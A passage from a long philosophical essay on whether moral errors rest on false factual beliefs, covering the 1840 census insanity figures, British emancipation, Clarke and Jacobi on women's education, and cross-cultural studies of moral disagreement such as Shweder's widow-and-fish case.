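The 1840 American census was the first to count people it called "insane and idiots". It listed 1 Black person in 144 as insane in the free states, but only 1 in 1,558 in the slave states. The rate for white people was nearly the same in both regions. The Southern Literary Messenger, a Richmond magazine, concluded in 1843 that emancipation would eventually be fatal to Black Americans and that slaves were probably the happiest class on the continent.

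Edward Jarvis, a Massachusetts doctor who specialised in insanity, at first believed the figures. IBW21, the Institute of the Black World's website, quotes an early article in which he praised slavery's "wonderful influence" on the moral faculties and wrote that it spared people some of the dangers of directing their own lives. He then turned from the state totals to the returns for individual towns.

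*Insanity among the Coloured Population of the Free States* (Jarvis, 1844) reported that the census had counted the 133 white patients at the state hospital in Worcester, Massachusetts, as insane Black people. Correcting this entry changed the recorded rate of insanity among Black people in Massachusetts from 1 in 43 to 1 in 129. The census also recorded six insane Black people in Scarborough, Maine, where it recorded no Black inhabitants. Jarvis listed eleven Maine towns with this kind of error, for which the census recorded a total of 5 Black residents and 37 insane Black people.

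Ordinary carelessness could produce such figures. The free states had about 9.6 million white people and 172,000 Black people, and the census listed 10,792 people there as insane. If both races had the same rate of insanity, about 190 of these would have been Black. If clerks then put one entry in ten in the wrong column, regardless of race, about 1,060 white people would be counted as Black and only 19 Black people as white. The Black total would be about 1,230, close to the census figure of 1,189. In the South, where the Black population was far larger, the same rate of error would have raised the Black total by less than a third.

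In April 1844, three months after Jarvis's full refutation appeared, John C. Calhoun, the Secretary of State and a slaveholder, used the census in a letter to the British minister, Richard Pakenham. Britain wanted slavery to end in Texas, and Calhoun argued that emancipation had made the condition of Black people worse wherever American states had tried it. James McCune Smith wrote a reply, *Protest Against Racism* (1844), for a mass meeting of Black New Yorkers, who sent it to the Senate. The American Statistical Association petitioned Congress, and former president John Quincy Adams raised the matter repeatedly in the House.

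Calhoun first answered that nobody had found any "gross or material errors". When Congress insisted, he gave the review to William Weaver, who had run the census and owned slaves. Weaver admitted the mistake at Worcester but explained most of the impossible towns by suggesting that the insane people there were vagrants. He added that the remaining errors were as likely to fall on one side as the other and would roughly cancel out. As the calculation shows, they would not, because there were over fifty times as many white people to misplace. Southern newspapers eagerly reprinted his defence.

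Jarvis changed his mind about the figures when he checked them, but Calhoun kept using them. The abolitionists did not depend on the figures, since they had opposed slavery before anyone counted the insane and would hardly have given up if the count had been right. The correction could have swayed people in between, such as doctors and editors who had taken the figures on trust, but nobody recorded how many of them changed their view of slavery. Congress took much more care over the next census, and Jarvis was among the experts who advised on it.

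### British emancipation as a forecast

In 1833 Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the British Empire. The colonial secretary called the plan a mighty experiment, and the historian Seymour Drescher examined it as one in *The Mighty Experiment* (2002). Adam Smith had argued that free labour is cheaper than slave labour in the long run, because a person who cannot own anything has no reason to work harder than he is forced to. Many abolitionists therefore predicted that paid workers would grow sugar at least as profitably as slaves had, while planters predicted economic ruin and bloodshed.

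Emancipation did not bring the bloodshed planters had predicted, but abolitionists were partly wrong to expect that free labor would sustain sugar production. Jamaica's sugar exports fell by about half once freed people could leave the estates. Output held up in Barbados, where freed people could find little land of their own, while Trinidad and British Guiana came to rely on indentured workers from India. In 1846 Parliament began to remove the tariffs that had protected the British colonies, which then struggled to compete with slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil. By the 1850s many people in Britain called emancipation a failure.

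Few people now think that Parliament should have kept slavery. Most committed abolitionists used the forecast as a supporting argument and would have opposed slavery without it. The forecast may have mattered more to members of Parliament who disliked slavery but feared the cost of ending it. If so, a false belief helped bring about a good decision, and a more accurate forecast might have delayed abolition. Correcting one factual error does not necessarily improve the moral judgment of someone who gives the victims' interests too little weight.

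Eric Williams, a historian and later prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued more cynically that Britain freed the slaves once the islands were no longer profitable. Christianity Today's *Free to Do What?* describes Drescher as "aggressively skeptical" of this argument. He thinks the slave colonies were still valuable when Britain turned against slavery. If he is right, Britain acted against its economic interest, though many of those who signed antislavery petitions had little money at stake.

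How one interprets the disappointing sugar figures also depends on what one thinks the experiment was testing. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson compares Haiti, Jamaica and the United States and stresses that freed people fought over the terms on which they would work. Many in Jamaica left the cane fields to grow food for their families. A planter saw idle land and concluded that free labour had failed, but to the people who had left, working for themselves was much of what freedom meant. Both could accept the export figures and still disagree about whether exports were what mattered.

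### Medicine and the education of women

Edward Clarke, a former Harvard professor of medicine, presented his case against educating girls the same way as boys as purely factual. In *Sex in Education; or, A Fair Chance for Girls* (1873), he accepted that right and wrong are the same for both sexes and that a woman has a right to do whatever she can do. But he argued that what women can do is a question for physiology, not ethics. He thought a girl could master Virgil and Euclid as well as a boy could, but that following a boy's routine of study would damage her health. He held that menstruation required periodic rest, and that girls who studied through it risked hysteria, neuralgia and disease of the womb.

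His evidence was mainly case histories and the pallor of American girls, which he compared with the red cheeks he saw in Europe. He also blamed the girls' ill health on corsets, heavy skirts and pie. He had no comparison group of similar girls who had studied less, so he could not tell how much of it came from school.

Clarke had a stake in the answer, since he fiercely opposed admitting women to Harvard Medical School, according to the National Library of Medicine. His critics pointed out that he did not object to women doing housework all month or working in factories, according to Wellcome Collection. He replied that mental effort used more vital force than housework and that labouring women "work their brains less".

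After the book appeared, Harvard Medical School made menstruation and rest the subject of its Boylston Prize. The judges read the entries without names attached, and Mary Putnam Jacobi, a New York physician, became the first woman to win (Speaker 2014, *The Question of Rest for Women*). Jacobi had prepared a thousand questionnaires asking women about their schooling, exercise, work, health and pain, and received 268 replies (Jacobi 1877, *The Question of Rest for Women During Menstruation*). Of the women who replied, 94 had never had pain, discomfort or weakness during menstruation, and another 46 had only slight or occasional pain. The other 128, nearly half, had serious pain.

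Jacobi found that the women with more education tended to suffer less, the opposite of what we would expect if study did the damage. About 55 per cent of the women without pain had taken the most demanding course, which included Latin and mathematics, compared with 43 per cent of those with pain. Of the same group, 16 per cent had continued advanced studies past the age of 22, roughly twice the proportion among the women with pain. The women without pain had also taken more exercise and had healthier families. Only nine of them habitually rested, so rest did not explain their lack of pain.

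Jacobi's method had weaknesses. Most respondents were well educated, and sickly girls may have left school early, which would make study look harmless even if it were not. She found that women with pain were more likely to have started school before age five. She also admitted that her figures couldn't show whether early rest would have prevented pain that began later. Still, her evidence was much better than Clarke's, and it counted against his claim. She concluded that healthy women had no need to rest during menstruation, though employers should let those in pain stop work. She thought women worked better with frequent short breaks throughout the month.

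Harvard gave Jacobi its prize, but its medical school did not admit women until 1945. Clarke's physiological claims cannot have been the only thing keeping them out. Jacobi observed that people usually find ways around human limits, and lose hope of doing so only when the limits belong to a race, class or sex other than their own.

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill argued that nobody could know the nature of women by observing them in subjection. He compared women to a tree kept half in a vapour bath and half in the snow, whose owners believe that it grows that way by itself. Asking women would not fully solve the problem, because a wife who depends on her husband has reason to hide what she thinks from him.

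Mill left open whether men and women were the same and argued that the law did not need to settle the question. If women could not do a job, competition would keep them out of it, and a ban would be superfluous. This argument is strong because it needs no factual premise about women's abilities, but it does need the evaluative premise that women are entitled to the same chance to try. A person who thought that wives owed their time to their husbands would reject that premise. The argument also implies that the evidence improves only after the policy changes. Jacobi could study educated women only because some schools had already taken the risk of educating them.

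### How false beliefs survived correction

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell (2018), in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, argue that false beliefs play a large role in moral exclusion. They think humans evolved a flexible moral psychology that makes them hostile to outsiders when there are signs of danger, disease or competition for resources. They compare this to a water flea, which grows spines and a helmet only if it detects predators. The signs can be false, because people learn about other groups largely from what others tell them. So a leader who benefits from hostility can produce it by persuading people that outsiders are dangerous.

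Buchanan and Powell give the example of a Nazi manual that told teachers to instil the Golden Rule, but to make clear that it applied only to racial comrades. The manual also told them to teach children that Jews were dangerous and subhuman. Buchanan and Powell call such dehumanising rhetoric a backhanded tribute to moral progress, because nobody would need it if people did not already think that human beings deserve consideration. On this account, people who believe the rhetoric are mistaken by the standards of their own values.

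The 1840 census fits this pattern well, with its frightening claim about free Black people and its powerful sponsor. But slaveholders often acted as if they knew such claims were false. In an 1852 speech, the abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, pointed to Southern laws that made it a crime to teach slaves to read. Nobody makes such laws about cattle, so the legislators evidently believed that enslaved people could learn, and feared what they would do with the knowledge.

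Michele Moody-Adams has a name for part of this: affected ignorance, which is choosing not to know what one can and should know. In an article of 1994 she argued that philosophers are too quick to excuse past slaveholders on the ground that their culture had hidden the wrong from them. People keep themselves ignorant by not asking questions, by using euphemisms, or by refusing to consider that a familiar practice might be wrong. Calhoun did something similar when he assigned the review of the census to the man who had produced it. (Laboratory experiments have since caught people avoiding free information about whom their choices hurt.)

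Someone who avoids the facts in this way has a false belief, or at least lacks a true one. But offering them the facts won't help much, because their ignorance serves a purpose. Moody-Adams's critics reply that it is unfair to accuse people of choosing not to know something that nobody around them had questioned. That is a reasonable excuse for a child raised on a plantation, but not for Aristotle, who wrote a reply to people who thought slavery unjust, or for Calhoun, who had the petitions on his desk.

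Anderson emphasises power, arguing that people who have it over others come to mistake what they want for what is right, and seldom hear from anyone who can make them listen. They may have the evidence in front of them all the time. One of her cases is John Newton, a deeply religious slave trader who had "no moral scruples" about the trade, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*. He captained slave ships until 1754, so he knew what happened on them far better than most of the people who later signed petitions against the trade. He published his own attack in 1788, after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade.

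Anderson therefore doubts that argument alone corrects the powerful. She gives more credit to petitions, boycotts, escapes and revolts, which make people's claims harder to ignore. These can work partly by supplying information. An enslaved man who risks his life to escape, for example, gives good evidence of what he wants. But protest can also succeed by making a practice harder to maintain, without changing anyone's mind. And people protest for bad causes too, as white crowds did against school integration in the 1950s. Anderson answers that bias is more likely to be corrected when everyone affected can take part in judging the result. This is plausible, but it assumes that everyone affected should have a say, which slaveholders denied.

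In *The Honor Code* (2010), Kwame Anthony Appiah examined the end of duelling, of footbinding in China and of Atlantic slavery, and found that the main objections to each practice were familiar long before people gave it up. He thinks the practices ended because people's ideas of what was honourable changed. British workers, for example, came to see slavery as an insult to manual labour, and so to themselves.

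However, people can be familiar with an argument without knowing the relevant facts. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how, within a few years of the campaign's start, Britain was full of pamphlets, poems, sermons and images that showed the horrors of the slave trade. Many people who had eaten West Indian sugar all their lives were probably learning how it was produced. Honour may explain why they cared about these horrors, but the pamphlets informed them of what was happening. Of the accounts considered here, Anderson's best explains the difference between Calhoun and the petitioners, because most petitioners could accept the facts without losing a fortune.

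### Hindsight and rationalisation

Historians and philosophers pick these cases because nearly everyone now agrees about them. Choosing cases this way makes it easy to see a false belief behind every bad verdict and to overlook false beliefs on the winning side, such as the forecasts about sugar. It also leaves out causes that many educated reformers supported and that now look terrible, such as the forced sterilisation of people doctors called unfit. The bias can also run the other way, because corrections that change minds quickly leave little controversy to write about. The famous cases may therefore exaggerate how hard moral error is to correct.

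It is also hard to tell whether a stated belief was a reason or a rationalisation. If someone's argument is refuted and he immediately finds another for the same conclusion, the first was probably not what convinced him. American defenders of slavery did change their arguments over time, from calling it a necessary evil to calling it a positive good. But someone who sincerely holds several reasons for a conclusion may keep it after losing one of them. One person's rationalisation can also become another's sincere reason. Calhoun may not have cared whether the census was right, but a reader in Boston who trusted it could sincerely believe what it implied about the effects of freedom.

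We also can't know how the history would have gone without the census or the pamphlets. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the British campaign to the circumstances of the American Revolution and to a particular group of people who came together in the late 1780s. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him, notes that many societies questioned slavery but that a lasting movement against it began only once. If abolition depended that much on circumstance, its timing is weak evidence about when people had learned enough to condemn slavery.

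## Comparisons between cultures

Anthropologists can ask living people what they really believe, which nobody can do with Calhoun or an Athenian slave owner. That made anthropology the natural way to test whether people who agree on the facts still disagree morally. If two groups with different upbringings judge an act differently but believe the same things about it, their disagreement looks basic. If differences in belief turn out to underlie every such disagreement, Michael Smith's claim that fully rational people would converge becomes more plausible.

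The first major collectors of customs did not run this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Disagreement* list two of them, Edvard Westermarck and William Graham Sumner. Sumner, an American sociologist, wrote that the mores, a people's binding customs, "can make anything right". But a list of what different peoples allow and forbid, however long, doesn't show what those peoples think they are doing.

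### One act, two meanings

The German psychologist Karl Duncker raised this objection in 1939. He belonged to the Gestalt school, which held that people perceive a thing as part of a larger whole, and he thought they perceive acts the same way. One of his examples, which Ragsdale recounts in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*, is charging interest on loans. This was a sin in biblical times and is routine today.

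A farmer whose harvest has failed might borrow ten sacks of grain to feed his family and have to return twelve. The lender profits from the farmer's desperation, and the family starts the next winter two sacks poorer. A merchant might borrow £10,000 to fit out a ship, earn £15,000 from the voyage and repay £12,000. Both lenders charge 20 per cent, but the second takes a share of a profit that the loan made possible, and the merchant is still £3,000 better off. Someone who thinks that people should not exploit need, and that those who fund a venture should share the proceeds, will condemn the first loan and accept the second. Duncker concluded that the period that condemned lending at interest and the period that accepted it were judging different practices.

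Solomon Asch, an American psychologist, developed the argument in 1952. He pointed out that relativists need cases in which people judge identical situations in opposite ways, but that relativists had mostly assumed the situations were identical. He thought absolutists made the same mistake when they called an act right or wrong regardless of its context.

Duncker's account of interest fits some of the history. Medieval canon lawyers generally allowed partnerships in which an investor shared the risk, and many people today object to payday loans. But the canon lawyers also condemned interest on a safe loan to a rich merchant, and Thomas Aquinas argued that a lender who charged for the use of money was selling the same thing twice. So the verdict on interest changed partly because loans came to be used for different purposes, and partly because people gave up a theory about money.

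A more general difficulty is that an observer must identify an act's meaning separately from the verdict on it. Ragsdale asked people to explain values they had ranked, and found that one person who put equality first meant something very different by it from another who put it last. He takes this as support for Duncker. But a person who dislikes equality may describe it as dragging everyone down *because* they dislike it. If any difference in verdict proves a difference in meaning, no observation could reveal a basic disagreement.

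### The Hopi and the birds

Brandt tried to meet Duncker's challenge by asking people what they believed. He interviewed Hopi people in Arizona in the 1940s and published the results as *Hopi Ethics* (1954). Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them. The play was rough and the birds seldom lived long. One informant told Brandt that the birds sometimes got tired and died, and that nobody objected. Brandt thought that white Americans were much less willing to accept treating animals this way.

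He then looked for a factual belief that could explain the difference. If the Hopi had thought that birds felt no pain, they might have seen the game as no worse than rough play with a doll. But his informants did not think this, nor did they think that an animal would be rewarded in an afterlife for its suffering. If anything, they regarded animals as closer to humans than white Americans did, which ought to have made them more protective. Brandt concluded that the two groups had a basic difference of attitude towards hurting animals.

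This is much better evidence than a list of customs, because Brandt identified the most likely factual explanations and checked them. However, a person can know that a bird feels pain without picturing it, and Brandt's interviews could not show that both groups grasped the bird's suffering equally vividly. If a basic disagreement is one that remains when people share the same true beliefs, he may have found one. Firth's test and the one Brandt proposed in 1979 also require people to imagine the facts vividly, so on those tests the question stays open. The Americans may not have met that requirement either, since someone who winces at the bird on its string may never have pictured how chickens are raised and killed for food.

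Moody-Adams made a broader objection in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). To show that the Hopi and white Americans were judging the same act in Duncker's sense, Brandt would have needed to know everything each group believed about the act, and she argued that no observer can be sure of knowing that. People rarely mention beliefs they take for granted. She also doubted that a culture has a single view for an informant to report. "Nobody objects" was one person's summary, and another Hopi might have disagreed.

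She is right that Brandt could not be certain. But her standard calls for equal caution about Duncker's view, because an observer who can't be sure that two peoples have the same beliefs can't be sure that they have the same values either. Her objection therefore doesn't support convergence. A critic who suggested a specific belief that Brandt had overlooked would have a stronger case, because somebody could then ask people about it.

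### Honour in the American South

The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) turned to social psychology for cases in which the two groups had more in common. Their main example comes from Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen's *Culture of Honor* (1996), which compares white Southerners with white Northerners in the United States. Nisbett and Cohen argued that many early settlers in the South came from herding communities in places such as Scotland. Thieves can drive off a herd, so a man known for violent revenge was less likely to lose his animals. This code of honour survived after most Southerners had stopped keeping livestock.

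*Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick 2014) describes two kinds of evidence that Southerners and Northerners in the United States judge violence differently. In surveys, white Southerners were more likely to call a man's violent response to an insult "extremely justified", and to disapprove of a man who did not respond. Nisbett and Cohen also sent employers letters from invented job applicants. One applicant had killed a man in a brawl after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. Another had stolen a car when his family desperately needed money. Southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than to the thief, while Northern employers treated the two alike.

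Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues also ran laboratory experiments at the University of Michigan, in which a man bumped into some male students and swore at them. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by 79 per cent in Southerners who were insulted and 42 per cent in those who were not. For Northerners, the rises were 33 and 39 per cent, so the insult made little difference to their cortisol levels.

Doris and Plakias argued that neither group was irrational and that Southerners had no economic interest in being quick to fight. The two groups seemed to agree about what counts as an insult and had no relevant differences in religion. Doris and Plakias therefore thought that the disagreement would probably persist under ideal conditions.

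Brian Leiter, and separately Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, questioned whether the studies reveal a disagreement about what is permissible. Southerners may only be more willing to forgive violence, or may think it justified to a greater degree. An employer can believe that the killing was wrong and still want to give the man a job. The cortisol figures are even less direct evidence of moral judgment, because they measure distress.

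Doris and Plakias also passed over a difference in what Southerners and Northerners believe about other people's thinking. In the Michigan experiments, insulted Southerners were more likely than Northerners to think that the insult had damaged their reputation for manliness. Joseph Vandello, Cohen and Sean Ransom reported in 2008 that Southern men overestimated how aggressive their peers were more than Northern men did. A man who expects others to despise or exploit him if he lets an insult pass has a reason to hit back that other men lack. If he is wrong about his peers, his approval of violence may be partly an error by his own values. Agreement about what counts as an insult is much less important than agreement about what happens to a man who ignores one. The Southern case is therefore weaker evidence of basic disagreement than Doris and Plakias supposed, though nobody knows how much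 of the difference would remain if Southern men learned what their peers really thought.

### The magistrate and the mob

Doris and Plakias's second example does include a check on beliefs. In an unpublished study, Kaiping Peng, Doris and colleagues gave Chinese undergraduates and American undergraduates of European descent a version of an old philosophical puzzle. Someone has committed a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. Unless the authorities punish somebody at once, the townspeople will riot and many will die. The authorities don't know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man. The American students tended to say that this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say that it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment.

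The researchers also asked factual questions, including whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would cause pain and suffering, and found no significant difference between the two groups' answers. Self-interest is an unlikely explanation, because the students had nothing to gain from either verdict.

A few questions can't cover every belief that might matter. A student may doubt that the authorities could keep the secret, or expect worse riots later if it came out, even though the story says that the plan works. Still, each group understood what was at stake for the man and for the town, which rules out the obvious factual explanation for their disagreement.

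Fitzpatrick argues that the study also shows agreement. The Chinese students blamed the townspeople, which suggests that they too thought something bad had happened to the man. Both groups may value individual liberty and communal harmony and disagree only about how to trade them off. He thinks this kind of disagreement is less troubling for moral realists, who believe that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. The philosopher Mark Alfano goes further, according to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, and holds that most moral disputes between cultures arise because the two sides weigh shared values differently or because one side doesn't know the facts.

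Alfano is right that people who weigh values differently can still understand each other. But disagreements caused by different weightings should not be classed with those caused by ignorance. The two observers of the irrigation schemes both valued welfare and equality and knew all the facts, yet they still chose differently. If the Chinese and American students differ in the same way, better information will not lead them to agree, however many values they share.

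### Accidents and omissions

Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) made a larger comparison of how much a wrongdoer's intentions count. They questioned 322 people in ten places: Los Angeles, a Ukrainian village, and eight small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and small farmers in Africa, South America, Asia and the Pacific. Participants heard stories about theft, physical harm, poisoning and breaking a food taboo, done either on purpose or by accident, and judged how bad each act was. Other stories varied the excuse, such as self-defence or a mistake about the facts.

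People everywhere gave some weight to intentions or excuses, but how much varied greatly. Intentions mattered most in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village and least on Yasawa, a Fijian island. The researchers suggested that the weight industrial societies give to intentions may be a fairly recent cultural development.

This difference could come from values or from what people paid attention to. Each story fixed what the person did and why, which suggests values. But Yasawans have a norm against guessing what is in other people's minds, so they may not have thought much about the intentions in the stories. In a 2019 study by Rita McNamara and colleagues, Yasawans normally judged a harmful accident more harshly than a failed attempt to do harm, but they judged the failed attempt more harshly when the researchers first got them to think about thoughts instead of actions.

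Nobody had told the Yasawans anything new or argued with them, so some of the difference between them and people in Los Angeles seems to depend on which known facts each group attends to. A defender of full information might say that the exercise helped the Yasawans consider everything relevant. A Yasawan elder might reply that it distracted people from the injured person by making them speculate about the injurer. Velleman's problem arises here too, because the facts were the same both times and someone had to choose which to make prominent.

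Linda Abarbanell and Hauser (2010) found a difference that is harder to attribute to factual disagreement. They gave moral dilemmas to rural Mayans in Mexico, in the local language. Educated people in industrial countries usually judge a harmful action worse than letting the same harm happen. The rural Mayans did not, although they did judge harm used as a means worse than harm that was a side effect. When asked about causation, the villagers gave actions a greater causal role than failures to act, as other people do, so a different belief about causation does not explain their moral judgments. They had also understood the stories. Fraser and Hauser think that some of their own cross-cultural work supports Doris and Plakias's conclusion better than the research on honour does, and checks like these are the kind that would justify that claim.

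These studies are not a fair sample of human morality, because philosophers looking for examples of disagreement tend to pick out the differences. Fitzpatrick mentions that John Mikhail found striking similarities across cultures in how people judge and prohibit battery. Even if we knew for certain that the rural Mayans and Californians had a basic moral disagreement about omissions, we would still know very little about how common such disagreements are.

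### What disagreement can and cannot prove

Realists usually say that most moral disagreement would disappear if everyone were informed, impartial and rational. They can explain a disagreement that seems to persist in several ways. The two sides may be applying the same principle in different circumstances, as when one society permits polygamy and another forbids it. They may disagree about a fact that the observer has missed, or one side may be biased. The question may also be indeterminate, so neither side is correct.

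Doris and Plakias replied that realists can't assume one of these explanations will work. They said someone has to check each case, and when the plausible explanations fail, realists should become less confident. They claimed to have good reason to doubt that people would converge, but not to have ruled out every alternative.

Fitzpatrick offers the realist another explanation. People absorb the norms around them in childhood and then mostly judge by quick intuition, often without being able to say why. Southerners and Northerners may never have compared their intuitions with their other beliefs and adjusted one to fit the other. If ideal conditions include that kind of reflection, the studies don't show what would happen under them. This is true, but a realist who makes this argument concedes that the facts alone may not be enough. The argument also gives no reason to expect that reflection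 would lead Southerners and Northerners to agree.

In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch (2008) defends realism without relying on hidden factual differences. He accepts that such differences explain some moral disagreements but thinks it overwhelmingly unlikely that they explain all of them. In a deliberately crude example, he imagines a plan to reform a Nazi by teaching him the physiology of pain and the psychology of humiliation, and pointing out that both apply to Jews as much as to "Aryans". He admits that his point is very hard to prove empirically, because observers must interpret each dispute before they can say where it comes from.

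Enoch thinks self-interest explains much of the rest. It would be surprising, he says, if the American South had thought slavery wrong and the North had thought it unobjectionable, or if the rich believed in socialism and the poor in libertarianism. Few people have a similar stake in whether a mathematical conjecture is true, which would also explain why there is less disagreement in mathematics. Self-interest does not easily explain the honour code, which now seems to bring Southerners little but trouble. But the code once protected their ancestors' herds, and Enoch allows that a way of life can distort judgment much as self-interest does.

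He is sceptical about indeterminacy. If there is no fact about whether abortion is permissible, people on both sides are mistaken, so the realist has to explain two errors instead of one. A realist who treated most controversies this way would also have few moral truths left to defend.

Enoch argues that moral truths can exist despite deep disagreement, just as many Greeks' acceptance of slavery does not show that it was ever permissible. This does not prove that moral truths exist, and he does not claim that it does. His argument seems right, but it does not settle how much disagreement comes from facts and how much from values. If people disagree because of self-interest or upbringing, more knowledge may not bring them to agree, whether or not one side is right.

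Some theorists, including Leiter, put more weight on disagreements among moral philosophers than on differences between cultures. Singh (2020), in *Moral Realism and Expert Disagreement*, cites a survey of professional philosophers in which about 26 per cent favoured deontology, which judges acts partly by duties and rights, and 24 per cent favoured consequentialism, which judges them only by their results. Another 18 per cent favoured virtue ethics and 32 per cent gave other answers. Hardly anyone would attribute this division to ignorance of ordinary facts. But philosophers can agree on a verdict and disagree about the theory behind it. Singh also cites evidence that the order in which philosophers read a set of cases affects their judgments, as it does other people's.

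### How far checking beliefs can go

No one has shown that any two groups share every relevant belief, and probably no one could. Alfano is therefore right that clear cases of fundamental disagreement are hard to find, but they would be hard to find even if fundamental disagreement were common. It is more useful to ask how much each check should change an observer's mind.

Suppose an observer is 60 per cent confident that a hidden factual difference explains a disagreement, and questions both groups about the beliefs most likely to explain it. If there is such a difference, the observer has an even chance of finding it. If there isn't, the observer will find nothing. After finding nothing, the observer should be 43 per cent confident (0.3 ÷ 0.7). If a second, equally good search also finds nothing, confidence should fall to 27 per cent. The second search has to cover different beliefs, because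 asking the Hopi again whether birds feel pain would add almost nothing. Brandt was therefore right that asking is worthwhile, although confidence never reaches zero and Moody-Adams is right that certainty is out of reach.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (revised March 2026), empirical studies of moral diversity have typically not been guided by the question of whether the disagreement would persist under ideal conditions. The Mayan study is valuable because it identified a belief that could have produced the verdict and then measured that belief.

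Finding that two cultures differ in a factual belief doesn't show that the belief causes their moral disagreement. Southern men may approve of fighting because they overestimate how aggressive their peers are, or they may overestimate it because they admire aggression. To find out which, researchers would have to correct the belief and see whether the men's approval of fighting changed.

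## Disputes that rest on religious and metaphysical premises

Some moral verdicts depend on metaphysical premises that no survey could test, such as a Hindu villager's belief about what a dead man thinks of what his widow eats. A Southern man's belief about what his peers think of fighting is different, because he could learn from a survey what they really think.

### The widow and the fish

In 1987 the anthropologist Richard Shweder, with Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller, compared moral judgments in Bhubaneswar, a temple town in eastern India, with those in Hyde Park, the neighbourhood around the University of Chicago. *Culture and moral development* (Shweder, 2012), the online edition of a later version of the study, describes the informants as adults and children aged five to thirteen. The Indian families were Brahmans and "Untouchables", and the American families were Jewish or Christian.

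The American and Indian groups both condemned a man who kicked a sleeping dog, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. But they disagreed about a widow who eats fish two or three times a week and an eldest son who has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. The Americans saw nothing wrong with either case, while the Indians thought both were grave wrongs. The Indians' answers to further questions suggested that they saw these wrongs as more than breaches of local custom.

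Shweder and his colleagues were testing the psychologist Elliot Turiel's theory that people everywhere distinguish moral wrongs, which involve harm, injustice or the violation of rights, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to school. The widow seemed to hurt nobody by eating fish, so the theory predicted that people would treat it as a breach of convention.

Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the Indians did see harm. People in Bhubaneswar believed that fish is a "hot" food that would stimulate the widow's sexual appetite. She might then have sex, which would offend her husband's spirit and lead to great suffering. They also believed that a son who ate chicken so soon would keep his father's soul from salvation. As Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) summarise the reply in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, people in both places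 would presumably agree that it is wrong to insult one's spouse, so they may share a morality of harm and disagree only about who gets hurt. Duncker's argument about interest has the same form. The reply also reflects a general principle of Turiel's school, that children use their beliefs about reality to give meaning to social events (Rottman and Young 2011, *Mechanisms of Moral Development*).

The reply identifies a real difference in belief, but it doesn't show that this difference explains the whole disagreement. A Chicagoan who came to believe in the spirit might still think that a living woman's freedom matters more than a dead man's displeasure. Psychologists have since run experiments that vary such factual assumptions. Some of the widows' behavior also fits the explanation badly. Marginal Revolution's *Status competition, rural Indian style* (2006) quotes Shweder on village widows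 who compete over who is most pure and won't even enter the house of someone who has eaten meat. It is hard to see how entering a house could have the same effect as eating a hot food.

Shweder himself argued that harm is only part of morality. He distinguished three moral codes, which cultures develop to different degrees. The ethics of autonomy deals with harm, rights and justice, and he thought Turiel had mistaken it for the whole of morality. The ethics of community deals with the duties of a person's role, such as son or widow. The ethics of divinity treats the person as a spiritual being who should avoid pollution, and it condemns degrading acts even if they hurt nobody. On this view, the widow who eats fish fails in her role and defiles herself, whether or not she offends her husband's spirit.

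Haidt and his colleagues tried to decide between these views by asking 360 adults and children in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities about offensive but harmless acts. In one story, a family eats its own dog after a car kills it. Unlike Shweder's team, the researchers asked whether anyone was hurt. Students at elite universities usually treated the acts as matters of convention or personal preference. Most other participants condemned them morally, and their emotional reactions to the stories predicted their verdicts better than their beliefs about harm did. Poorer people condemned the acts more often in all three cities, and class mattered much more than city.

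This is fairly good evidence against the idea that all moral condemnation comes from a belief about harm. But Haidt and his colleagues counted a wish to stop or punish the act as a sign of moral judgment, and people punish breaches of convention too. In 2016 and 2020, Berniūnas and colleagues used questions closer to Turiel's and still found people making moral judgments about acts they had called harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the question as open. Turiel's explanation may well be right about much of the widow's case, but we can't safely assume it holds for every taboo.

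Wainryb, in *Moral Development in Culture*, shares Moody-Adams's doubt that a culture has a single view. People with less power often have different interests from those with more, and some resent or resist the customs that others defend. A widow who misses fish may share her neighbours' belief in spirits and still think the rule unfair, or she may privately doubt that belief. If she doubts it, she and her neighbours disagree in the same way as Bhubaneswar and Chicago.

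### Abortion and moral standing

Americans also see harm to beings whose status other people dispute. When Turiel and two colleagues asked American students about abortion in 1991, many of those who opposed it appealed to the harm done to the unborn child.

The usual argument against abortion has three premises: it is wrong to kill someone with full moral standing (the same claim not to be killed that an adult has) unless there is an extremely strong reason, a fetus has full moral standing, and abortion kills it. If all three are true, abortion is wrong unless there is such a reason. Hardly anyone disputes the first premise or the third. The second combines a view about what property gives a being full moral standing with a claim that the fetus has that property.

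| Proposed basis of full standing | When a human being would have it | How one could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Being a living human organism | From fertilisation, or about two weeks later, when the embryo can no longer split into twins | Embryology, plus a view about what counts as one individual |
| Being able to feel | Probably not until well into pregnancy | Neuroscience |
| Having a rational soul | At fertilisation, or some weeks later | No observation would show it |
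| Being aware of oneself over time | Some time after birth | Psychology |

Embryology shows that fertilisation produces a cell with a new human genome, which will develop into a baby if all goes well. Neuroscience provides some evidence about when a fetus can feel pain, but experts disagree. Many put it at about 24 weeks or later, while Stuart Derbyshire and John Bockmann argued in 2020 that some pain might be possible from 12 weeks. These findings don't determine which row of the table matters. Someone who chooses self-awareness has to explain why it is wrong to kill newborn babies, and someone who chooses being a human organism has to explain why a frozen embryo matters as much as a child.

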